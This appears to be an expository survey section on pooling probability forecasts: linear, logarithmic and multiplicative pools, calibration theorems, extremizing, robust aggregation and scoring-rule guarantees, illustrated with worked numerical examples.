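Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calls a forecaster "realistic" if her average score matches the score her own forecasts imply, which is a weaker condition than calibration. He shows that when realistic forecasters are pooled linearly, their disagreement worsens the expected score and improves the actual score by the same amount, so the pool is underconfident by exactly twice the disagreement. In the two-signal example, each forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.16 and gets it. Someone who believed the average would expect 0.189 and get 0.131, a gap of 0.058, which is twice the disagreement of 0.0288. The result covers a family of scores that includes the Brier score but not the logarithmic score. It also extends to forecasts of several quantities at once, such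 as inflation and growth, for which Krüger knows of no earlier result.

Because the linear pool is too wide, some forecasters average quantiles instead of probabilities. They take the mean of the forecasters' medians, the mean of their 10th percentiles, and so on. In the temperature example, this gives a normal distribution with a variance of 2, which is narrower than the linear pool but still too wide for the actual error of 1.5. Krüger proves that, under mild conditions and a standard score for forecasts of quantities, averaging the quantiles of realistic forecasters gives a forecast that is underconfident but, on average, at least as confident as the linear pool. He also proves that averaging quantiles never preserves auto-calibration when outcomes sometimes fall between the forecasters' quantiles.

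### Whether another kind of average would work

Dawid and colleagues allow the formula for yes-or-no events to include the prior probability π:

q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₀π,

with weights that sum to 1. They ask when this can be the correct probability of the event for someone who has heard both forecasts. They prove that the three weights can't all be positive. The proof in the previous section but one explains why: someone who always announces the prior is also a calibrated forecaster, so giving the prior a positive weight only adds another member to the average. If the prior has no weight, the formula can be correct only if the experts always agree or one of them gets no weight because the other's forecast makes hers redundant.

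A negative weight on the prior can be correct. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two experts each watch eight different flips. An expert who sees six heads gives the next flip a 0.7 chance of heads. If both experts say 0.7, they have seen 12 heads in 16 flips between them, and the correct probability is 13/18, or 0.722. Here the general formula gives each expert a weight of 10/18 and the prior a weight of −2/18. The prior's weight is negative because both forecasts include the prior, which would otherwise count twice.

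In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää examines whether any other kind of average does better. He considers all "strict means", which are rules that return the common forecast when all forecasters agree and otherwise stay strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts. These include the logarithmic pool on yes-or-no questions, trimmed averages and, in most realistic cases, the median. He calls a rule efficient if, in some probability model, it produces the correct probability given all the forecasts. He proves that no strict mean is efficient for calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree, as long as each has a finite amount of information.

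Suppose two calibrated forecasters predict a yes-or-no event, and the highest probability either of them ever announces is 0.9, which forecaster 1 sometimes announces. The event must happen in 90% of the cases where forecaster 1 says 0.9, so a correct pool must average 0.9 over those cases. A strict mean never rises above 0.9, and it falls below 0.9 whenever forecaster 2 says something lower, so forecaster 2 must also say 0.9 in all of those cases. By the same reasoning, forecaster 1 must say 0.9 whenever forecaster 2 does. Setting these cases aside and repeating the argument for each next highest forecast shows that the two forecasters must always agree.

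Rules that may return the lowest or highest forecast avoid this difficulty. In Satopää's example, two people predict whether a fair die will show an even number. One learns only whether it shows a 1, so she says 0 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't. The other learns only whether it shows a 6, so he says 1 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. The correct pooled forecast is 0 for a 1, 1 for a 6 and 0.5 for anything else. It always lies within the range of the two forecasts, but when one person knows the answer, it matches that person's forecast. The equal-weight average instead gives 0.2 for a 1 and 0.8 for a 6.

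A pooled forecast can be inefficient without losing calibration. Suppose three forecasters each say 0.6 or 0.4, and never all say the same. When two of them say 0.6, the event happens 80% of the time, and when two say 0.4, it happens 20% of the time. If everything else is symmetrical, each forecaster is calibrated. The midpoint between the highest and lowest forecasts is then always 0.5, which is calibrated because the event happens half the time, but it uses none of the forecasters' information. The linear pool can't fail in this way because it retains some of that information, though it loses calibration.

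### Deferring to two experts

Philosophers have studied this problem as a question about trust. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, imagines someone who has not yet heard today's forecasts from two weather forecasters, Al and Bert. She plans to adopt Al's probability of rain if she hears only Al's, Bert's if she hears only Bert's, and a weighted average of the two if she hears both. Gallow proves that no probability function allows this unless she is certain that Al and Bert will agree. The proof shows that her plans imply E[(A − B)²] = 0, where A and B are the two forecasts. The left side of this equation is the disagreement term from the earlier proof.

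Gallow's mathematics is close to that of Dawid and colleagues, but Gallow also concludes that the three plans together would make each forecaster an unbiased guide to the other. Someone who held all three and heard 0.8 from Al would expect 0.8 from Bert on average. Two forecasters who sometimes differ can't both be unbiased guides to each other. In the two-signal example, when one forecaster says 0.8, the other's average forecast is 0.61. A well-informed colleague's forecast will usually be less extreme than one's own, even if neither has made a mistake.

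The result affects any theory on which people should defer to more than one authority. Philosophers have proposed deferring to objective chances and to one's own future opinions, and have usually defended each principle separately. Gallow's proof means they also need to explain what to do when the authorities conflict, and they cannot answer with a fixed weighted average.

Gallow argues that letting the weights depend on the forecasts doesn't help in general. Suppose a friend saw that both forecasters said 1/3 but can't remember, for either one, whether it was for rain or for no rain. Each forecast of rain is then either 1/3 or 2/3. The contradiction follows just from assuming that rain has probability 1/3 if both say 1/3 and probability 2/3 if both say 2/3. The weights make no difference when the forecasters agree, so changing them can't remove the contradiction.

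Gallow suggests two solutions. The person consulting the experts could rank them, follow Al whenever they conflict, and use Bert's forecast only as evidence of Al's. Or she could keep averaging and stop deferring to either expert alone. For the friend's report, Gallow gives an example of the second solution in which all four combinations of forecasts are equally likely and she averages with equal weights. If she then hears only that Al said 1/3, her probability of rain is 5/12. If she hears only that he said 2/3, it is 7/12. Her probability is closer to 1/2 than Al's in both cases, so she treats his forecast on its own as overconfident, and the same holds for Bert's.

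Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the impossibility to every strict mean, including the logarithmic pool on a single question, if the experts have finitely many possible forecasts. Linear averaging gives different results depending on whether it is done before or after updating on shared evidence, and Gallow regards this as merely a symptom of the difficulty of deferring to two experts. But the logarithmic pool gives the same result in either order and still doesn't allow deference to both experts, so the two problems are more separate than Gallow suggests.

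Wroński and Gyenis also find that one expert's forecasts can determine whether the other deserves full trust. In their example, a parent asks two kindergarten teachers whether a child ate a cookie with peanut butter filling. Dan remembers only the cookie's color and says 0.4 or 0.6. Eve remembers only its shape and says 0.3 or 0.7. A parent who uses a strict mean can't fully trust Eve, because whenever she says 0.7, Dan's lower forecast brings the result below 0.7. Wroński and Gyenis find this troubling and suspect that the conditions fail to capture perfect trust. A simpler explanation is that averaging is the wrong pooling rule, since a parent who multiplies the odds instead can fully trust both teachers.

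They add that multiplying the odds fails for other pairs, such as one expert who says 0.7 or 0.8 and another who says 0.6 or 0.9. But the plain product is correct only for a prior of 0.5, and neither of these experts can be calibrated with that prior, because neither ever goes below 0.6. Dawid and colleagues give the general formula, which multiplies the two experts' odds and divides by the prior odds. It applies when the experts' information is independent once we know whether the event happened. With a prior of 0.75, this formula allows full trust in both of these experts too.

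A later article on whether averaging is compatible with Bayesian updating appeared to contradict the 1995 results. In *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, Dawid and Mortera (2020) found a mathematical error that invalidates the article's main result. The theorem that the weights can't all be positive is therefore unaffected. The case against ordinary averaging is also unchanged, because the short proof for yes-or-no events doesn't depend on that article.

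### When the forecasters are overconfident

The main reply to these theorems is that they assume calibrated forecasters, while real forecasters are often overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves note that the forecasts people combine are frequently too narrow, and that the extra width from linear pooling helps explain why the method works so well in practice.

The proof for yes-or-no events can be adapted to measure this effect. Define a forecaster's overconfidence as E[p²] − E[Yp], which is 0 if she is calibrated and positive if her forecasts are too extreme. The same algebra then gives

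E[Yq] − E[q²] = w(1 − w)·E[(p₁ − p₂)²] − (weighted average of the members' overconfidence).

Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence by an amount that depends only on the weights and on how much the forecasters disagree. If the forecasters are overconfident by exactly that amount, their average is neither overconfident nor underconfident.

In the two-signal example, two badly overconfident forecasters can have a perfectly calibrated average. Suppose both overrate their signals and say 0.941 or 0.059 instead of 0.8 or 0.2. When they agree on 0.941, the event does happen 94.1% of the time, and when they disagree, their average is 0.5, which is also right. But if both had seen the same signal, they would always agree, and the event would happen only 80% of the time when their average was 0.941. With five such forecasters and five independent signals, the average is underconfident again. If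 four say 0.941 and one says 0.059, the average is 0.76, but the event happens 98.5% of the time.

The reply also explains why averaging is correct when exactly one of two weather models is right and nobody knows which. Suppose each model independently forecasts a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of rain, equally often. If the first model forecasts 0.9, it has an even chance of being the right one, and then the probability of rain is 0.9. Otherwise the second model is right, and its forecast is 0.5 on average. An aggregator who sees only the first model's 0.9 should therefore put the probability of rain at 0.7. To the aggregator, each model is overconfident, and averaging the two forecasts corrects for exactly that overconfidence.

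So the reply explains why averaging often works, but it doesn't guarantee that averaging will work in a particular case. Forecasters' overconfidence depends on how well they judge their own evidence, while their disagreement depends largely on how much of that evidence they share, so nothing ensures that the two match. Choosing different weights may not help either. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if every member's forecast is too wide, every linear pool of them is too wide. For instance, if the outcome is normal with variance 1 and the members forecast normal distributions with the same mean and variances of 2 and 3, no average of the two can have a variance below 2.

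The evidence on real forecasters is mixed. Satopää cites studies that found good calibration among meteorologists, bookmakers, tournament bridge players and economic forecasters, and the theorems apply almost directly to groups like these. He also discusses the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Moving the project's equal-weight averages away from 0.5, known as extremizing, significantly reduced their squared error, so the averages were underconfident even if the project's members were overconfident.

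## Private information, and corrections to the pooled forecast

Suppose every member of a group gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, argues that the probability the group should give it depends on what the members know in common. If they all reached 70% from the same evidence, the group should stay at 70%. If each started at 50% and then found supporting evidence that the others lack, the group should go above 70%. If each started at 80% and then found opposing evidence that the others lack, the group should go below 70%. For two members whose evidence is independent given whether the hypothesis is true, the group's probability should be 84% in the second case and 58% in the third.

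If two experts on the climate panel both start at 0.5 and each reaches 0.9 from separate evidence, the correct pooled forecast is 0.988. Dietrich and List therefore recommend preserving unanimity only when the members share their evidence. They limit external Bayesianity in the same way, because it assumes everyone learns the same thing. If three members each learn something different that doubles the odds, the group should multiply its odds by eight.

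### The multiplicative pool

For private evidence, Dietrich and List propose a requirement they call individualwise Bayesianity. For every member i and every likelihood function L,

F(P₁, …, Pᵢ^L, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)^L.

The pooled forecast must be the same whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterward. Otherwise, someone who controls when a member receives information can influence the result.

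Dietrich and List prove that, for forecasters who give every world a positive probability, only multiplicative pools meet this requirement. These have the form

P(ω) = c · P₀(ω) · P₁(ω) · … · Pₙ(ω),

where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution and c rescales the results to sum to 1. Multiplicative pools clearly qualify, since multiplying one member's probabilities by L multiplies the whole product by L.

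For the converse, suppose all n members start with the uniform distribution, which gives every world the same probability, and call their pool P₀. Member 1 then receives evidence with likelihood function P₁. Her prior was uniform, so her new forecast is P₁. The pool must update on the evidence in the same way to meet the requirement, so it becomes proportional to P₀P₁. Member 2 then receives evidence with likelihood function P₂, and the pool becomes proportional to P₀P₁P₂. After n steps the members hold the forecasts P₁, …, Pₙ, and the pool is proportional to P₀P₁⋯Pₙ. Any set of positive forecasts can arise in this way, so no other rule meets the requirement.

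The members' prior determines the reference distribution P₀. If they share a prior p and nobody has private evidence, they all report p, and the pool should also be p. This requires P₀ to be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. Each of the n reports includes the prior, and P₀ removes the n − 1 extra copies. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example with a prior of 0.8 and two reports of 8/9. Multiplying the odds counts the prior twice and gives 8 × 8 = 64, or a probability of 0.985. Dividing by the prior odds of 4, as Dawid and colleagues do, gives the correct odds of 16, or a probability of 0.941.

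Dietrich derives the same formula from Bayes' rule, assuming that the members' evidence is independent given each hypothesis. The group then needs to know only what each member believed before and after receiving her evidence, not the evidence itself. If the members' priors differ, Dietrich and List suggest combining them with the logarithmic pool, because the priors rest on shared background information. The group then multiplies the result by the ratio of each member's posterior to her own prior, Pᵢ/pᵢ.

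In the two-signal example from the previous section, two reports of 0.8 have odds of 4 each, so the multiplicative pool has odds of 16 and gives the correct probability, 0.941. If both forecasters had read the same signal, the pool would still give 0.941, but the event would happen only 80% of the time. With five forecasters reading one signal, the pool would give 0.999.

The correct probability of 0.941 lies outside the range of the reports, so no average can reach it. This can also happen when the forecasters disagree. With a prior of 0.5 and independent evidence, reports of 0.7 and 0.8 should give 0.903. In the example with two normally distributed signals, Gneiting and Ranjan find that the correct rule is a weighted sum in which both weights exceed 1. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5 and grows without limit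 as p approaches 1. When both signals have variance 1, the correct probability is

q = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(p₁) + √2 · Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

This takes two reports of 0.76 to 0.977.

### What the reports leave out

An aggregator who sees only the forecasts can't tell whether to average or multiply them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives an example with a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one of the coins at random, two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and both give "two-headed" a probability of 2/3. The right pooled probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched different flips.

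A long record of forecasts can help. Two forecasters who sometimes disagree can't be reading the same signal in the same way. But a record without outcomes may not be enough, as another of their examples shows. In medical terms, suppose a patient has one of four equally common conditions, A, B, C or D. One doctor's test shows whether it is one of A and B, and another doctor's test shows whether it is one of A and C. The recovery rates could be either of these:

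| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second possibility | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Under both possibilities, each doctor gives recovery a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, and all four combinations of forecasts are equally common. When both say 0.7, the patient has condition A, and the correct probability of recovery is 0.8 under the first possibility and 1 under the second. Only a record of recoveries can show which possibility is right.

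### Extremizing

An aggregator who lacks this information can still move the pooled probability away from the middle. A common formula for extremizing raises the pooled odds to a power a:

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^a,

where p is the pooled probability and q the corrected one. If p comes from a logarithmic pool of n equally weighted forecasters, a = 1 leaves it unchanged and a = n gives the multiplicative pool with a uniform reference distribution. Choosing a value between them is a guess about how much of the forecasters' evidence is separate.

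Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute the need for extremizing to two causes. The first is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so forecasts near either end mostly err toward the middle. If the evidence warrants 0.9, a forecaster can be too high by at most 0.1 but too low by as much as 0.9. Reports of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98 would then average about 0.85, which is too low. The median, 0.9, avoids this problem.

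The second cause is that forecasters allow for their own ignorance. If half of them know enough to say 0.9 and the rest know nothing and say 0.5, the average is 0.7. Getting back to 0.9 requires raising the odds to a power of about 2.6. This effect also distorts the median and the average of log-odds.

*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012) tested extremizing on forecasts of political events by more than 2,000 people. Averaging the forecasts and then extremizing the result reliably gave the lowest errors, with a strength of 3 to 4, where 1 means no change. The median was a close second, while extremizing each forecast before averaging did much worse. Other sets of forecasts may need a different strength. Ungar and colleagues note that one could argue for no extremizing at all when everyone gives the same forecast. That would be right if agreement were a sign of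 shared evidence, but in the two-signal example the average needs correcting only when the forecasters agree.

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) extremize the average of log-odds instead, and estimate the power from more than 1,300 experts' data. According to the post *Aggregating forecasts*, the method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a beta-transformed linear pool, even though the data didn't fit the model's assumptions about how forecasts are distributed. Another post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, cautions that extremizing adds a free parameter. The power that would have worked best on past questions may be too high for the next set, especially if the forecasters have started to share sources.

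The formula also pushes every forecast away from 0.5, which can be the wrong direction. In the earlier example where 2% of loans default, suppose two analysts with independent evidence each give a loan a 10% chance of default. The correct probability is then 38%. Extremizing with a power of 2 lowers the forecast to 1.2%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore extremize away from the marginal mean, which for a yes-or-no event is the base rate. In log-odds, with π as the base rate, this gives

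logit(q) = logit(π) + a · (logit(p) − logit(π)),

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. With a = 2, this gives the correct 38% for the loan.

Satopää and Ungar's own method is linear and applies to forecasts of quantities. It multiplies the distance between the average forecast and the marginal mean by a constant. In the previous section's temperature example, the best forecast is the sum of the parts the two forecasters see, but their average is half that sum. Doubling the average's distance from the long-term mean corrects this.

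Like averaging log-odds, extremizing each question separately can make forecasts incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen and the pooled probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Squaring the odds changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7. Rescaling them to sum to 1 again makes each probability depend on the list of alternatives.

### A model of overlapping information

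Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar wanted to set the amount of extremizing from a model instead of by trial and error. In their model, many small pieces of information each count for or against an event, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and reports the correct probability given that sum.

In the simplest version, every forecaster sees a share δ of all the information, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their information in common. The best pooled forecast q then satisfies

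Φ⁻¹(q) = α · (average of the members' Φ⁻¹(pᵢ)),

where

α = γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ) and γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ).

We can read γ as the effective number of forecasters. It is n if they have nothing in common and 1 if they all know the same things. For two forecasters who each see 30% of the information and say 0.7, the results are:

| Overlap λ | Effective number γ | Factor α | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
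| 0 | 2 | 2.65 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

Even moderate overlap in the forecasters' information removes most of the need for extremizing. The pooled forecast needs more extremizing when the group is larger and more diverse, and less when its members work together.

The forecasters can also use different amounts of information. Satopää and colleagues prove that the plain average on the Φ⁻¹ scale is then more likely than not to need extremizing. Extremizing can still make an individual forecast worse.

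They estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question, without any past outcomes. Forecasts far from 0.5 suggest that the forecasters are well informed, and similar forecasts suggest that their information overlaps heavily. These estimates are possible despite the coin example because the model's assumptions provide information that is missing from the forecasts. If two forecasters both say 0.8, complete overlap fits best, so the fitted rule leaves the forecast at 0.8 even if their signals were independent.

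The test data came from 44 "superforecasters", chosen for their accuracy in the previous year of a forecasting tournament. They answered 123 questions, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date, with about 24 forecasts per question. The 2014 version of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* gives Brier scores of 0.132 for the average probability, 0.128 for the average of log-odds and 0.123 for the overlap model. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.152. The overlap model was also the best calibrated.

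These are modest gains on a small set of questions. The model also uses a prior of 0.5, but only 23 of the 123 events happened, so it may have pushed some forecasts in the wrong direction. Satopää and colleagues add that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because the members are well informed and share what they know.

### Beta-transformed and spread-adjusted pools

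With a record of past outcomes, an aggregator can estimate the correction directly. Gneiting and Ranjan study two methods that start from the linear pool. Let Fᵢ(y) be the probability that forecaster i gives to the outcome being y or less. The beta-transformed linear pool is

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₙFₙ(y)),

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. If both equal 1, the result is the ordinary linear pool. For yes-or-no events, the same curve transforms the pooled probability. In the two-signal example, setting both parameters to 3 turns 0.8 into 0.942, almost exactly the correct figure, and leaves 0.5 unchanged.

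For forecasts of quantities, this method stays coherent because the cumulative probabilities still rise from 0 to 1 after it transforms them. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, for continuous forecasts that cover the same range as the outcome, there is always a choice of α and β that gives the outcome's percentiles a variance of 1/12, which is necessary for calibration but not sufficient.

The spread-adjusted linear pool narrows or widens each member's distribution around its own median μᵢ by a common factor c, and then averages:

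G(y) = w₁F₁(μ₁ + (y − μ₁)/c) + … + wₙFₙ(μₙ + (y − μₙ)/c).

In the temperature example, a factor of 0.71 lowers the linear pool's average variance from 2.5 to 1.5. The forecast's stated uncertainty then matches its error, but its center does not move. Someone who added the two forecasters' information could move the center and reduce the error to 1.

Both methods require estimates of the weights and the extra parameters. Gneiting and Ranjan choose the values with the best logarithmic score on past cases, then test the fitted pools on later ones. Their first test forecasts the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport two days ahead. The eight members are runs of a weather model that use data from different forecasting centers, with each run converted into a normal distribution. They fitted the pools on 500 days and tested them on 559.

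The second test uses daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index, with 4,133 days for fitting and 4,298 for testing. One member models how volatility changes over time, and the other models how each day's return depends on the day before. The table shows logarithmic scores on the test days. Lower scores are better, and they can be negative because probability densities can exceed 1.

| | Temperature | S&P 500 |
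|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 2.041 | −3.458 |
| Linear pool | 2.010 | −3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.961 | −3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.960 | −3.470 |

For temperature, correcting the linear pool helped more than pooling had. The variance of the percentiles was 0.057 for the linear pool, well below the ideal 0.083, and the two corrections raised it to 0.070 and 0.072. The estimated factor c was 0.77. For stock returns, the linear pool's variance was already 0.079, c was 0.94, and the corrections made almost no difference. A single model with both changing volatility and dependence on the previous day scored −3.473, slightly better than any pool of the two separate models.

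Gneiting and Ranjan conclude that the plain linear pool may be the best choice when past data are scarce, because a poorly estimated correction can add more error than it removes.

### Recalibrating after pooling

The beta transformation is a special case of recalibration, which replaces each pooled forecast with how often the event happened in past cases that had the same pooled forecast. In the two-signal example, the aggregator would replace an average of 0.8 with 0.941. With enough data from stable conditions, recalibration makes any pool of yes-or-no forecasts calibrated.

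Recalibrating a pooled forecast can't recover information that pooling has discarded. If the prior is 0.5 and the forecasters have independent evidence, reports of 0.9 and 0.5 should combine to 0.9, while two reports of 0.7 should combine to 0.845. Both pairs average 0.7, so recalibrating the average gives them the same probability, between the two correct ones.

Recalibration also depends on the forecasters' sources staying the same. If the two forecasters in the two-signal example start reading the same signal, each stays as well calibrated as before, but the recalibrated forecast of 0.941 is too high.

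### Rules for unknown information

Another approach is to choose a rule that does tolerably well whatever the forecasters know. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected squared difference between the pooled forecast and the forecast of someone who knew all the signals and their reliability. This equals the amount by which the pool's expected Brier score exceeds that person's. A robust rule keeps the largest possible regret low.

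Without any assumptions about the forecasters' information, no rule for combining their forecasts does better in the worst case than always predicting 0.5. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli and colleagues (2017) imagine two forecasters who each see a different fair coin flip, and an event that happens exactly when the flips differ. Each forecaster always says 0.5 and is calibrated. Together they know the outcome, but their reports never vary, so any rule has a regret of at least 0.25, which is the worst-case regret of always predicting 0.5.

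Much better guarantees are possible for two forecasters whose signals are independent given the outcome. The simple average has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which occurs, for example, when one forecaster knows the outcome and the other knows nothing and always says 0.5, so the average is always off by 0.25. Arieli and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. In *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) used an algorithm to search for a nearly optimal rule, and Chen and colleagues reported its regret as 0.0226.

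Chen and colleagues consider a harder problem in which the signals reveal only something about the risk. A patient may belong to a high-risk or a low-risk group, and the aggregator doesn't know how high either risk is. They propose multiplying the two forecasters' odds and raising the product to the power 0.585, which is the same as extremizing the equal-weight logarithmic pool with a power of 1.17. They prove that no rule can have a worst-case regret below 0.0234. Their rule's is 0.0255, compared with about 0.03 for earlier rules designed for the easier problem.

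In the two-signal example, this rule turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.835. The table compares its regret with that of averaging and multiplying.

| | Separate signals | Same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.014 | 0 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0 | 0.020 |
| Chen and colleagues' rule | 0.008 | 0.001 |

The guarantee doesn't cover forecasters who read the same noisy signal, because their errors are not independent. The rule still does well in that case because it extremizes only a little. An aggregator who knows the signals are separate should multiply, but one who can't tell loses less by extremizing slightly than by assuming the signals are either separate or shared.

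## What pooling guarantees about accuracy

In the two-signal example, averaging two calibrated forecasts produces a forecast that is uncalibrated but more accurate. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.160, and their average has a score of 0.131. Someone who knew how reliable the signals were could use both reports to reach 0.118, so averaging achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement. The remaining gap of 0.013 is due to miscalibration, and recalibrating the average would eliminate it.

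Averaging never makes a forecast less accurate than its members are on average, provided that the measure of error is convex. Let L(p) be the loss from forecast p once the outcome is known. L is convex if, for any two forecasts and any weight w between 0 and 1,

L(w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂) ≤ w·L(p₁) + (1 − w)·L(p₂).

When the Brier score or the logarithmic score is graphed as a loss against the forecast probability, the curve between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. A linear pool of two forecasters therefore has a loss no larger than the weighted average of their losses. Adding forecasters one at a time extends this result to any number of them. Since a weighted average can't exceed its largest value, the pool's loss is also no larger than the worst member's. Both limits hold whatever the outcome and however good or bad the forecasters are.

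For the Brier score we can say exactly how much the pool gains. Let q be the linear pool and x the outcome, and write each member's error as pᵢ − x = (pᵢ − q) + (q − x). If we square both sides and take the weighted average, the cross term disappears because the differences pᵢ − q average to 0. This leaves

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − x)² = (q − x)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − q)².

The left side is the members' average score, and the last term is their spread around the pool, so the pool's score is better than the members' average by exactly the spread. For two forecasters, the spread is w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)². Averaged over all cases, this is the same expression that measured the pool's underconfidence in the proof about calibrated forecasters, so the disagreement that makes the pool underconfident also improves its score. In the two-signal example, the average spread is 0.029.

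### The average member and the best member

A pool can be more accurate than its members are on average but less accurate than its best member. Suppose one forecaster's signal is right 90% of the time and the other's 60%, the signals err independently, and both forecasters are calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. The equal-weight average scores 0.126, which is better than 0.165, the mean of the two scores, but worse than the first forecaster's score. In general, an equal-weight average of two forecasters scores better than both only if their Brier scores differ by less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts.

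Adding members helps on average if nobody knows in advance which ones are better. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that when forecasters join in random order, the expected convex loss of their equal-weight average never rises as the group grows. The average of three forecasts is also the average of the three possible two-member averages, so by convexity its loss is at most the average of their losses. If the order isn't random, adding a member can increase the expected loss. For example, if two forecasts have independent errors with mean 0 and variance 1, their average has an error variance of 1/2. Adding a copy of the first forecast raises it to 5/9, because that forecast's error now counts twice.

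### Losses that are not convex

Classification error measures only whether the forecast favors the right answer. It jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of the true answer falls below one half, so it isn't convex, and the guarantee fails.

Suppose that on every question, two of three forecasters assign the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the third assigns it 0.1, and that they take turns being the third. Each forecaster favors the wrong answer on a third of the questions. Their average assigns the true answer 0.433 every time, so it always favors the wrong answer. But its squared error is 0.321, which is lower than their average squared error of 0.377.

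Majority votes have a similar problem, which Condorcet noticed in 1785. If each juror is independently right 60% of the time, three jurors reach the right verdict 64.8% of the time. Adding a fourth juror lowers the rate to 47.5% if a tie counts as an error, and adding a fifth raises it to 68.3%. Mattei and Garreau find that if jurors can abstain, which makes ties possible with odd numbers too, accuracy eventually stops alternating between rising and falling as jurors are added.

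They also prove that, under some technical conditions, once the group is large enough, each new member makes an error on a yes-or-no question less likely if an unlimited group would favor the right answer, and more likely if it would favor the wrong one. They tested this on a neural network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions, randomly switching off parts of it for each prediction to get many different forecasts. On 443 test images, the logarithmic score of the average forecast improved steadily as they added forecasts, but accuracy showed no clear trend overall. It rose on the images that a very large group would classify correctly and fell on the others.

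A second test used people's predictions of upcoming films' ratings. Squared error fell as the crowd grew for all three films. Two non-convex losses, which level off for large errors, rose as the crowd grew for the two films where the crowd's average was more than 10 points off. When a large error is penalized little more than a moderate one, scattered predictions have an advantage because some may land near the true rating, and averaging removes that chance.

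In *Ensembles in machine learning*, Mattei describes neural network ensembles as very strong on the logarithmic score but less impressive on accuracy. A better Brier score doesn't guarantee fewer classification errors either, so someone who cares only about accuracy should test a pool's accuracy directly.

### A pool for each scoring rule

Strictly proper scores can also fail to be convex. The spherical score, where higher is better, divides the probability of the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes. Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities of 0 and 0.2 to an event that happens. Their spherical scores average 0.121, but their linear pool assigns the event a probability of 0.1 and scores 0.110.

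Neyman and Roughgarden restore the guarantee by choosing a pooling method that matches the scoring rule. Their approach gives the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score. Under the spherical score, it gives a forecast of 0.114, which scores 0.128, better than the members' average score.

The matched pool improves on the members' average score by the same amount in every possible world, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. The amount is the same because the pool is constructed so that its score differs between any two worlds by exactly as much as the members' average score does. If another forecast guaranteed at least as large an improvement, it would score at least as well as the matched pool in every world, and therefore also in expectation under the matched pool's own probabilities. This is impossible with a strictly proper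 score, because only the matched pool itself has the best expected score under those probabilities.

The three-world example shows the difference between matched and unmatched pools. The table gives each pool's improvement over its members' average score. A negative number means the pool scored worse than that average.

| | If a is actual | If b or c is actual |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, linear pool | 0.045 | 0.045 |
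| Brier score, logarithmic pool | 0.124 | −0.043 |
| Logarithmic score, linear pool | 0 | 0.223 |
| Logarithmic score, logarithmic pool | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each world, then rescales these means to sum to 1. Before rescaling, its logarithmic score equals the members' average score in every world, so any improvement over that average comes entirely from rescaling. In this example the geometric means sum to 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 improves the score by −ln 0.9 = 0.105.

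A forecaster paid by a scoring rule can use this result to secure a profit. She hires experts, pays each a weighted share under the same rule, reports the matched pool, and keeps the difference. Experts who are all paid by one client under one scoring rule can also raise their total payment, whatever the outcome, by agreeing to report the matched pool instead of their own opinions.

The max-min standard is cautious. If all members report 0.8, the matched pool is 0.8 and the guaranteed improvement is zero. In the two-signal example, the correct probability after two reports of 0.8 is 0.941, which scores better on average but worse when the event does not happen. The theorem suits an aggregator who knows nothing about the source of the forecasts and wants to be sure of doing no worse than picking an expert at random.

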